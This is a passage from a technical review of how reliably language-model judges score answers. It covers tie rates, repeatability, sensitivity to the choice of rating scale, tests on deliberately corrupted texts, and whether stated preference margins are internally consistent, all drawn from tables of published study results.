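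When most scores fall in such a narrow range, many pairs tie. In 50.1% of pairs, Llama 70B, rating from 1 to 5, gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4 preferred. Counting ties as correct raises the figure to 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs tied, and Llama reversed GPT-4's preference in only 7.4%. Subtracting the two figures gives the tie rate for the other judges too.

| Judge, 1–5 scale | Agreed with GPT-4 | Tied | Disagreed | Agreement when scores differed |
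|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 74% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% | 57% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |

The large and small Llama models gave tied scores equally often. When a model's scores were not tied, its ordering matched GPT-4's 87% of the time for the large model and 57% for the small one, where guessing would give 50%. Ties and wrong orderings are therefore separate problems. A judge like Llama 70B seems to contain more information than its whole-number ratings convey, so Girrbach and colleagues tried to extract finer scores from the models' probabilities and internal activations.

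This test used GPT-4 rather than people as the reference, which limits what it can show about the spread of ratings. The rejected answers may have been good ones that narrowly lost, in which case a 7 is reasonable, so high scores for them don't prove miscalibration without human ratings of the same answers. Human ratings are also bunched together. Guessing the same rating every time matched 60% of the human labels on HelpSteer2, so at least 36% of randomly drawn pairs of answers there must tie in the human labels. This is only a rough baseline because those pairs include answers to different prompts, but Llama 70B's tie rate of 42.5% does not look much worse.

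On FLASK, GPT-4's ratings of 2,001 answers were more spread out than the human ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.32 compared with 1.10, according to Girrbach and colleagues' summary of the data. Averaging several people's ratings may have narrowed the human spread.

In *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), an older model, Llama 3 8B, gave mostly 7s and 8s when rating its own answers from 1 to 10, and its ratings tied on 43% of pairs. Newer models' ratings sometimes bunch lower on the scale. On the learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, human raters put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the three language models put more than 4.2% there.

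Sunkavalli tested whether judges themselves compress quality differences. On ENEM, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Much of this pattern could be a statistical artifact, because an essay with an unusually high human score probably got a lucky rating, and any second rater would tend to score it lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. Every judge still compressed the differences on two of the four sets. The third set showed no clear compression, and on the fourth, made up of long narratives, the judges typically exaggerated the differences.

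The judge in the code study described earlier also exaggerated differences, with a gap 2.8 times the human's. According to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the two disagreed almost entirely about the raw code. For clarity of names, the human and the judge gave the cleaned-up versions average ratings of 4.60 and 4.65, but they gave the raw versions 2.05 and 1.10. So no single multiplier would correct the spread of all judges' ratings, and the same judge may compress differences on one task and exaggerate them on another.

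A model's ratings can be close to human ratings on average and still fail to separate better answers from worse ones. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. On a 0–5 scale, the models' average rating differed from the human average by 8.5% of the scale for open-ended chatbot answers and by 10.2% for judgments of whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the intraclass correlation, which compares errors with the real differences between items, was 0.52 for the chatbot answers and 0.91 for the sentences. If people's average ratings differ little from one answer to the next, a model can stay close to all of them even if it can't tell which answers are better.

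On the chatbot answers, the students also agreed with one another more than the models did. Li and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.90 for the average of 12 people and 0.63 for the average of six models. Part of that gap comes from panel size, because averages over more raters are more reliable. The standard adjustment for panel size gives about 0.43 for one person and 0.22 for one model. For the sentences, it gives 0.79 for one person and 0.84 for one model, so the models were at least as consistent with one another as the people were.

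Some early studies reported a different distortion, in which a model judge's score for one quality pulled its other scores toward it. Rao and Callison-Burch cite 2024 work on such effects by Stureborg and colleagues, and relate them to the halo effect in human raters, where a good overall impression raises every score. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between sub-scores after accounting for essay quality. An initial comparison across two exams suggested that model judges were at least as prone to halo as people. But when both scored the same traits of the same essays, no model judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters, and Sunkavalli regards the question as still open. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

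### Repeatability

Girrbach and colleagues also had each judge rate every answer ten times, using the same prompt and moderate randomness (temperature 0.7). They measured how often a rating matched the judge's most frequent rating for that answer. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched it 70–80% of the time, while Llama 8B and Prometheus 7B, another model trained for judging, matched it 40–50% of the time. If a judge gives its most frequent rating 75% of the time, two of its ratings for the same answer will match at most 62.5% of the time.

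Sunkavalli's results look much better. At the same temperature, nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed an average of two. The studies used different models and different measures. Reliability compares the variation among repeated scores of the same essay with the variation between essays, so a judge whose scores often change by one step can still separate strong essays from weak ones. But when nearly every answer gets a 7 or an 8, a change of one point can reverse the ranking of two answers.

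Some of this instability comes from temperature, a setting that the user controls. For Sunkavalli's judges, setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs and shifted their average scores by no more than 9 points in 1,000. But a repeatable score may just be one draw from a wider distribution. Haldar and Hockenmaier had Qwen3 32B label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source. It was right 79.2% of the time with randomness turned off, 79.4% in a typical run with randomness, and 80.6% when they took the majority label from three such runs. The 2023 paper on G-Eval, an early judging method, describes making use of this variation by drawing 20 scores from GPT-4 and averaging them.

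Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks don't show how often people repeat their own ratings, because nobody asked the annotators to rate the same answers again. The closest comparison is in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), where a human annotator and GPT-4o each labeled the same news articles by topic twice. The person's two sets of labels agreed at an alpha of about 0.80, and GPT-4o's at 0.93. The study tested only one person, and choosing a topic has clearer answers than rating quality. For rating scales, Stranges and Yang cite psychological research showing that people's ratings become less repeatable when a scale has more than ten points.

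The claim that model judges are less repeatable than people has little support. Weak judges are clearly inconsistent, but strong ones may well be more consistent than a person. On SummEval, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges agreed with themselves more than human raters agreed with one another, except when rating fluency. That comparison favors the judges, since a person would presumably also agree with themselves more than with a colleague.

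Consistent scores are less useful than they seem if they are systematically wrong. Sunkavalli compared each judge's error with the typical difference between the two trained human raters. Even when averaged over three runs, the best judge's scores were more accurate than the second human's on only one of the four sets of English essays, and only slightly. On another set, the judge's error was nearly twice the difference between the human raters (3.54 points against 1.88).

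None of these studies had the same people both rate answers one at a time and compare them in pairs, so they cannot show how often a person's ratings contradict that person's own preferences. Some contradictions are inevitable. Suppose a person's ratings of any answer vary from day to day with a standard deviation of one point, and two answers differ by one point in that person's average rating. Two separate ratings would then put the answers in the wrong order about 24% of the time, even if the person would easily pick the better one when shown both. A model judge whose ratings sometimes contradict its pairwise verdicts may therefore be no less consistent than a person.

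## Experiments that change only the scale or the amount of error

Human ratings are noisy, which limits what any comparison with them can show about a judge. Two kinds of experiment don't need human ratings. In one, researchers have the judge score the same answer on two scales, such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 100. The scores should match once they are converted to a common range. In the other, researchers keep the scale fixed and damage the text by known amounts, for example by misspelling 10% of the words and then 20%, to see whether the score changes by a corresponding amount.

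### The same answers on thirteen scales

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the scale, testing 13 of them. GPT-5-mini answered questions from eight benchmarks, ranging from competition mathematics to open-ended writing, and then scored its own answers for correctness, completeness and quality. For the scoring, the researchers gave the model the lowest and highest allowed scores, along with a reference answer if there was one, and asked for a single number without an explanation. They then converted each score to its position between the two limits, from 0 to 100, so a 4 on the 0–5 scale and an 8 on the 0–10 scale both become 80.

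The table shows some of the results for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts.

| Scale | Average score after conversion | Answers more than 10 points from their 0–5 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 23.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 28.8% |

A scale from 0.74 to 1.48 is unusual, but even the ordinary change from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the average by 4.1 points. The effect was much smaller on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, where the 0.74–1.48 scale lowered the average by only 1.1 points.

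Across six benchmarks and the 12 alternatives to the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to the nearest whole number on a 0–5 scale moves a score by at most 10 points, so coarseness alone doesn't explain these differences. Variation between runs may explain some of them. Kim and colleagues set the judges' temperature to zero, but they don't report how many scores change when a judge uses the same scale twice.

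The study also can't show which scale gives the right score, and 0–5 is the reference only by convention. On Arena-Hard, 28.8% of the scores on the 0.74–1.48 scale were more than 10 points from the 0–5 scores, but only 13.8% were that far from the 0–100 scores. Part of the apparent problem with the 0.74–1.48 scale therefore comes from the judge's unusually high scores on the 0–5 scale.

On tasks that call for judgment, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. But this pattern did not hold for every task. Arena-Hard calls for judgment, yet its figure was 9.9%, lower than the 14.6% for AIME, a mathematics competition. The largest figure, 26.0%, came from IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions.

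### Which features of a scale matter

Widening the scale helped somewhat. When Kim and colleagues kept the lower limit at 0.74 and raised the upper one from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of scores more than 10 points from their 0–100 values fell from 16.0% to 9.6%. The position of the limits mattered far more than the width, as ranges of similar width show.

| Range | Scores more than 10 points from their 0–100 value | Most common score | The same score after conversion |
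|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 15.9% | 4.0 | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% | 4.6 | 90 |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 12.4% | 4.07 | 100 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 16.0% | 7.0 | 100 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% | 7.0 | 80 |

On the 6.2–7.2 scale, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0. It seems to have used 7.0 as a top mark, although 7.0 is only four-fifths of the way up that scale. Scores become less reliable when the judge favors a number some way below the maximum like this. A maximum that isn't a round number doesn't always have this effect, since the judge readily gave 4.07 when that was the maximum. The study doesn't explain why the judge favors 7.0 over 7.2 but not 4.0 over 4.07, which is a question about the model's internals.

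The 59.2% figure is less reliable than the 81.5% figure. A 4.6 on the 3.7–4.7 scale is exactly 10 points below the maximum, so a tiny rounding error in the computer's arithmetic could decide whether it counts as "more than 10".

The language of the instructions also changed the results. With English instructions, 28.8% of the Arena-Hard scores on the 0.74–1.48 scale were more than 10 points from their 0–5 values. For the same English answers, the figure was 53.8% with Korean instructions, 63.8% with Chinese and 31.8% with Japanese.

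*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) found similar effects on more ordinary scales. Five recent models rated 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales. The scales varied in length, in whether they allowed fractions, and in whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved a text's score, up or down, by an average of about a tenth of the scale. It also moved about 20% of the texts across a boundary between low, middle and high.

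Rounding explains some of that movement. Switching between fractions and whole numbers on a three-point scale moved scores by an average of 0.146 on a range from 0 to 1. Rounding alone would move them by about 0.125 on average if they were evenly spread. But on a 21-point scale, where rounding can move a score by at most 0.025, the average change was 0.078. The models ran at their default or recommended settings, so ordinary variation between runs may account for part of the rest.

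Negative numbers affected toxicity ratings most, apparently because they changed what zero meant. Toxicity runs from none to a lot and has no opposite. On a scale from −5 to 5, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it is the midpoint. A mildly toxic comment rated 2 would then fall in the top third of the scale. People make similar mistakes. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which people used the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10.

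If a prompt gives only the two limits of a scale for answer quality, a judge might treat the bottom as the absence of merit or as active harm.

### What larger judges gain

Kim and colleagues then compared 17 judges on two sets of questions with known answers, using the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

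| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Scores that moved more than 10 points | Average gap between correct and wrong answers on the 0–5 scale, converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 75.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.898 | 25.0% | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 23.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.875 | 88.0% | 31.3 |
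| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 11.2 |

Stronger judges generally gave steadier scores, but larger judges weren't always steadier. In the GPT-OSS family, 51.1% of the 20-billion-parameter model's scores changed, compared with 16.7% for the 120-billion one. In the Qwen3 family, the share rose with size, from 15.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 21.0% for the 32-billion one. Llama 3.1 70B was much better than the smaller Llama model at telling correct answers from wrong ones, yet 94% of its scores changed.

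A judge can therefore order answers well and still give unstable scores. The last column also shows that judges with similar ordering accuracy can differ widely in the size of their score gaps. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.7-Plus gave correct answers the higher score about equally often, but the average gap was 45 points for GPT-4o-mini and 81 for Qwen3.7-Plus. If a developer used these gaps as reward margins, the margin for a correct answer would be nearly twice as large with Qwen3.7-Plus as with GPT-4o-mini.

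### Two prompt fixes

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. The first listed every permitted score, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The second told the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer, the minimum to a completely wrong one, and something in between to a partly correct one.

Defining the ends of the scale worked better than the list. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, 93.7% of the scores for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had been more than 10 points from their 0–5 values. The list reduced this share to 81.1%, and defining the ends reduced it to 28.6%. The reductions were smaller on Arena-Hard, from 97.1% to 93.7% with the list and to 71.6% with defined ends. On the 0.74–1.48 scale, which had produced fewer of these large differences, defining the ends reduced the share from 28.8% to 14.1% on Arena-Hard, but only from 36.4% to 30.6% on IFEval.

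On MATH-500, defining the ends of the 6.2–7.2 scale cut the figure from 64.8% to 3.2%. This result is hard to interpret because the paper gives two different average MATH-500 scores, 86.5 and 97.8, for the same generator, judge and 0–5 scale. That difference is much larger than any effect of the scale on this benchmark.

The measure of success also makes the second fix look better than it is. GPT-5-mini gave full marks to 78.9% of answers on the 0–5 scale, so any instruction that encourages full marks will bring scores on the other scales closer to those. A judge that gave every answer the maximum would be perfectly consistent across scales, but its scores couldn't distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

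Defining the ends of a scale is unlikely to fully solve the problem. Jo and colleagues' prompts described the low end, middle and high end of every scale, and scores still moved by a tenth of the range. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference, and giving the models more time to reason helped only slightly. The simplest remedy is to use one conventional scale throughout a project so that the scores are comparable with one another, though the scale's steps may still be uneven.

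### What changes of scale do to rating gaps

If ratings formed an interval scale, changing the rating scale might shift or stretch all the scores, but it would not affect the ratio of any two differences between scores.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini scored eight models' answers to the Arena-Hard prompts on six scales. The models ranked in the same order on all six, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them varied.

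| Scale | GPT-OSS-20B's lead over GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B's lead over Gemma 3 4B | First lead divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 14.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |

The first lead ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 times the second. These two leads show the problem more clearly than most. The best model's lead over the worst was steadier, at 50 to 59 points, and the three conventional scales roughly agreed. Small leads were the least reliable. GPT-4o-mini's lead over Gemma 3 12B ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points, though judging noise could explain some of that variation.

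These figures are averages over 500 prompts, which smooth out changes in individual scores. The scores for a single pair of answers are not averaged this way. If one answer's score moves by 10 points and the other's stays the same, the gap between them changes by as much as the step from 7 to 8 on a 0–10 scale.

Li and colleagues, whose comparison with 12 graduate students appears above, also measured how well each model's scores agreed across the 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. They allowed fractions on all three, so rounding to whole numbers did not affect the agreement. Averaged over six models, the intraclass correlation was 0.96 on moral choices and 0.74 on open-ended chatbot answers, where it ranged from 0.48 for Mistral 7B to 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so these figures include some random variation.

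The results favor the 0–5 scale overall. Agreement between the models' and students' average scores was 0.85 on 0–5, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. But on the chatbot answers, 0–10 did best (0.57, against 0.52 and 0.47), though that comparison used only 25 answers. A scale that matches people's average scores may also be poor for choosing among good answers, if the judge gives most of them full marks and leaves them tied.

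*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) found worse problems in older judges, GPT-3.5 and four open models with 7 billion parameters. Scores on five- and ten-point numerical scales agreed better with each other than five-point scores did with verbal labels running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Yes-or-no verdicts agreed poorly with ten-point scores. GPT-3.5 had the best chatbot benchmark score of the five but was less consistent than Mistral 7B, so general ability was a poor guide to consistency. In Kim and colleagues' larger and newer set of judges, however, more able models were usually more consistent.

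### Texts with a known amount of error

A judge could give matching scores on every scale and still space them badly. Detecting that requires texts whose differences are known in advance.

Arize's *Why You Should Not Use Numeric Evals for LLM As a Judge*, written when GPT-4 was new, describes a test of GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral on passages in which a set share of the words were misspelled. The models were asked to report that share on a scale from 0 to 10, so that 3 meant 30%. GPT-4 typically gave a 10 to every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. When asked to report the share of sentences expressing sadness, it gave a 10 to everything above 30%. Claude's scores varied widely between runs, and Mixtral, the smallest of the three models, came closest to the correct scores.

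These results are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2025, Arize published a follow-up, Chavali's *Testing Binary vs Score Evals on the Latest Models*, which used GPT-5-nano and other newer models. According to a summary on the website Plushcap, scores were more consistent than before but still tended to plateau, particularly for spelling errors.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) increased the amount of error in finer steps. They randomly altered between 5% and 50% of the characters in 545 student responses to questions about workplace and personal dilemmas. In their scoring system, GPT-5-family models identified features of each response, and a regression trained on human ratings converted those features into a score from 1 to 5.

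| Characters altered | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| 10% | 3.21 |
| 20% | 3.08 |
| 30% | 2.98 |
| 35% | 2.80 |
| 40% | 2.24 |
| 50% | 1.70 |

The first 30% of errors lowered the score by 0.13 points, and the next 10% lowered it by 0.74. This uneven drop is close to what the designers wanted. The test was meant to measure judgment and teamwork, so spelling should make no difference until the response becomes unreadable. A score that fell steadily with each misspelling would have been worse, because equal increases in error don't cause equal losses in quality.

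The same difficulty affects other ways of damaging a text. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes tests that delete a chosen fraction of an answer's final sentences, corrupt its numbers, or pad it with repeated sentences. Someone who deletes the last fifth of an answer knows exactly how much text they removed but not how much harm they did, because that fifth might be a polite closing or the only warning about a drug's side effects.

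Many such tests check only the order of the scores. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) removed 30% and then 50% of the evidence available to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and reports that scores fell further when more evidence was removed. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) degraded drone images in stages and computed the rank correlation between how severe the damage was and how far the score dropped. Drops of 1, 2 and 50 points would give the same perfect correlation as drops of 10, 20 and 30.

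Sometimes a model's performance doesn't even fall as the amount of error increases. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) added increasing noise to data that GPT-5-mini had to label. Its accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, but on only 49 of 138 datasets of numerical tables. The model may have relied on memorized associations or other shortcuts instead of the numbers. Or it may have had less accuracy to lose on the other 89, since it tended to do worse on them even without noise.

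Artificial errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. According to the limitations section of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the test responses repeated the same standard sentences word for word, so the judge's task was closer to spotting a sentence than to deciding whether a claim was true. The paper concludes that its measured error rate of 4.72% is probably lower than a realistic rubric would produce.

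Real answers differ in several ways at once, so the reward margin between two answers depends on how much each fault matters relative to the others. Experiments that vary one fault at a time can't measure this. A judge could take off exactly one point for every 10% of words misspelled and still give a 9 to a fluent answer with a dangerous drug dose. To turn an error rate into a reward margin, researchers would need people's choices between answers damaged in different ways, which neither Arize nor Walsh and Ivan collected.

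## Are the stated amounts consistent with one another?

Researchers can also check a judge's numbers against one another, without human ratings or texts with known errors. If all the numbers come from one hidden score per answer, the judge's margin for answer A over answer C must equal its margin for A over B plus its margin for B over C.

### Adding up the margins

Suppose a judge compares answers two at a time and rates A better than B by 2 points and B better than C by 1 point. If both margins come from the same three scores, A must be better than C by 3 points. But when the judge compares A and C directly, it rates A better by only 1.5. All three margins fit the ranking A, B, C, so checking only the ranking would not reveal that no three scores could produce them.

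One way to measure the inconsistency is to add the margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, which gives 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the margins were consistent, the sum would be zero. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses this sum to split a set of margins into a part that one score per item can explain and a cyclic part that such scores can't explain. In the example, the best-fitting scores put A above B by 1.5, B above C by 0.5, and A above C by 2, each half a point away from the stated margin.

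The same logic applies to ratios, except that they multiply. If price matters twice as much as comfort, and comfort three times as much as color, price should matter six times as much as color. In *CritLens* (2026), a language model produced 117 sets of such ratios for everyday decisions, including ones about travel and electronics. Only 57.3% met the usual standard of consistency, which allows for some error.

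Gaps between individual ratings always add up, so the useful check is whether each gap matches the margin the judge states when it sees both answers. If a judge rates answer A 9 and answer C 6 but states a margin of 1.5 when comparing them directly, a developer has two estimates of the reward margin, 3 and 1.5.

Rating scales make such a mismatch hard to interpret. A point in a direct comparison might represent a larger difference in quality than a point in a rating. Also, if no margin can exceed 9 points, a judge who gives margins of 6 and 5 can't report the combined margin of 11, however careful they are.

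### Flights, apartments and hotels

Dollar amounts avoid both problems because they have a fixed unit and no upper limit. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of questions. One kind asked for the most the person would pay for a single item, such as a flight. The other gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the two offers.

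If a model's answers reflect a single value for each item, the amounts it states for separate items should match its direct comparisons between them. Suppose a model states that a traveler would pay up to $300 for a five-hour flight and $220 for an eight-hour one. If the tickets cost $260 and $200, the traveler comes out $40 ahead with the short flight and $20 ahead with the long one. The short flight is the better offer by $20, and the model should give that figure when asked to compare the two offers directly. An answer of $45 would be $25 more than the stated amounts imply.

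The study covered 19 flights, 21 apartments and 3 hotel rooms, each room at three prices. With three descriptions of preferences for each domain, this came to 300 questions. Each model answered every question 15 times in separate sessions.

For each of the nine combinations of domain and preference description, Ford and colleagues first looked for the item values that best reproduced a model's average answers, letting every item take any value. To test whether chance could explain the remaining error, they simulated answers for which the fitted values were exactly right apart from run-to-run variation. The error was too large for chance to explain in all nine combinations for five of the models, and in four for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B.

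Qwen had the better record despite having the largest average remaining error of the six for both flights and hotels. Its answers evidently varied so much between runs that chance could account for errors that would have stood out in a steadier model.

For flights and apartments, the remaining error averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of the offers' typical price, depending on the model. On flights, this was about $8 to $18. For hotels, the error was 18.9% to 44.9%, or $104 to $247 a night. Part of this difference comes from the design, because each flight group had 19 adjustable values for 38 questions, which can absorb a lot of disagreement, while each hotel group had only three for 23.

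Ford and colleagues then compared the direct estimate for each of 48 pairs of offers with two alternatives. The first was the sum of two steps through a third offer, as in the example with A, B and C, and they tried two such routes for each pair. The second was the difference between two separate valuations, adjusted for the prices.

| Model | Direct estimate differed from two-step sum | Preferred offer reversed | Direct estimate differed from separate valuations | Preferred offer reversed |
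|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

When Ford and colleagues asked the question differently, the amount usually changed but the preferred offer rarely did. Direct estimates differed from separate valuations in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, while the preferred offer reversed in 2.1% to 12.5%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the first range counts every statistically detectable difference, however small, and the second leaves out possible reversals where one estimate was too close to zero for its direction to be clear.

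Large disagreements with separate valuations were more common for hotels than for flights, but reversals were less common. Across the six models, the disagreement was clearly at least a quarter of the offers' average price in 37 of 72 hotel comparisons, but the preferred hotel reversed in only one. For flights, the disagreement was that large in just 6 of 108 comparisons, but the preference reversed in 12. The hotels ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so the better offer was probably far enough ahead that even a large error didn't change which one was preferred. Similarly, a judge could pick the right answer in nearly every pair with an obvious winner and still be badly wrong about how much better it is.

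### Why asking again does not help

A natural response to unreliable numbers is to ask several times and take the average. Ford and colleagues explain why this can't make the amounts consistent. They divide each answer into three parts:

answer = amount implied by the best-fitting values + fixed discrepancy + random variation

Averaging shrinks only the random variation and leaves the fixed discrepancy as it was.

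In the example with A, B and C, suppose the judge's long-run average answers are 2, 1 and 1.5, and single answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even the best-fitting scores leave a discrepancy of 0.5 in each margin. If we ask each question n times, the formula from Ford and colleagues gives an expected squared error of 1/(3n) + 0.25. The typical error is then about 0.76 points with one answer per question, 0.52 with 15, and 0.50 with 1,000.

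Fixed discrepancies can also accumulate. A model that overstates every small improvement by $2 will overstate the total by $32 over 16 steps. Ford and colleagues tested four sequences in which a single feature, such as travel time, changed gradually. With two steps, the average difference between the sum of the steps and the direct estimate of the whole change was between 0.5% and 8.3% of the offers' price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, it was between 10.5% and 36.2%. Some of this growth is random variation, since a sum of 16 averages is noisier than a sum of two. Four sequences are also too few to establish a general rule. But the results give reason not to estimate a large reward margin by adding up many small ones.

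Averaging over different judges is more promising, because their discrepancies may partly cancel. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eight small open models compare news summaries and recorded the probability each model gave to either summary being better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds should add up like margins. If they did, a ranking based on the full probabilities would match one based only on which summary won. But for six of the eight judges, discarding the amounts gave a ranking closer to people's, though in some cases only slightly. When all eight judges were pooled, keeping the amounts gave the better ranking, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.47. The amounts therefore held some usable information, but for most of these judges it improved the ranking only when combined with information from the others.

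### Noise around one ranking, or several rankings

Inconsistent amounts would matter less if models still ranked answers consistently. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers to chatbot questions. Llama 3.1 70B's separate ratings conflicted with its direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs. Its direct comparisons also contradicted one another in 15.2% of the small sets of answers tested.

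Many of these conflicts involve ties, which makes them less alarming. The first figure includes pairs in which the judge gave both answers the same rating but chose one when it compared them directly. In the second, A usually tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. That can be reasonable if each answer is slightly better than the next and only the difference between A and C is large enough to detect. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found the same pattern when six small judges compared school texts and student essays. Almost no triples formed a full cycle in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

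Repeated forced choices allow a stricter test. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out several conditions that the choice between A and C might have to meet. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A win at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that A win at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two original shares:

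if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of the two

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter and predicts a share of exactly 78%. Strong stochastic transitivity is thus a looser version of the additivity test. It must hold for any increasing curve that turns margins into probabilities, as long as the same curve applies to every pair.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026) used this condition to test whether inconsistent choices are just noise around one ranking. They had seven open models choose repeatedly between all pairs of 50 jokes, 50 people in dilemmas about self-driving cars, 50 cities and 50 radioactive isotopes. They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated the shortfall that chance would produce if every choice followed one ranking and one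 curve.

The observed shortfall was larger than chance would produce in nearly all cases, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The size of the effect varied widely. With the prompt and order fixed, the typical excess over chance was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas but a negligible 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

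Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose a model follows the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although each individual choice follows a consistent ranking. When they fitted a mixture to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city size, the main ranking placed Denver 41st and two minor ones each placed it third. Denver is actually the 19th-largest city in the United States. Mixtures usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking did.

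If judges of answer quality work this way, they might put accuracy first in some verdicts and style first in others. Averaging many runs would then mix the two standards rather than measure either one more precisely.

But several rankings can't be the whole explanation. The shortfall in OLMo's choices about half-lives was 7.7 points larger than expected by chance, yet the mixture model found only one ranking behind them. The same was true of Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, with an excess of 3.3 points. The excess could also arise because a model is less certain about some items than others. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, but only A's score is noisy, with a standard deviation of 3. A will beat B 63% of the time and C 75% of the time, while B will beat C almost always. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though there is only one ranking.

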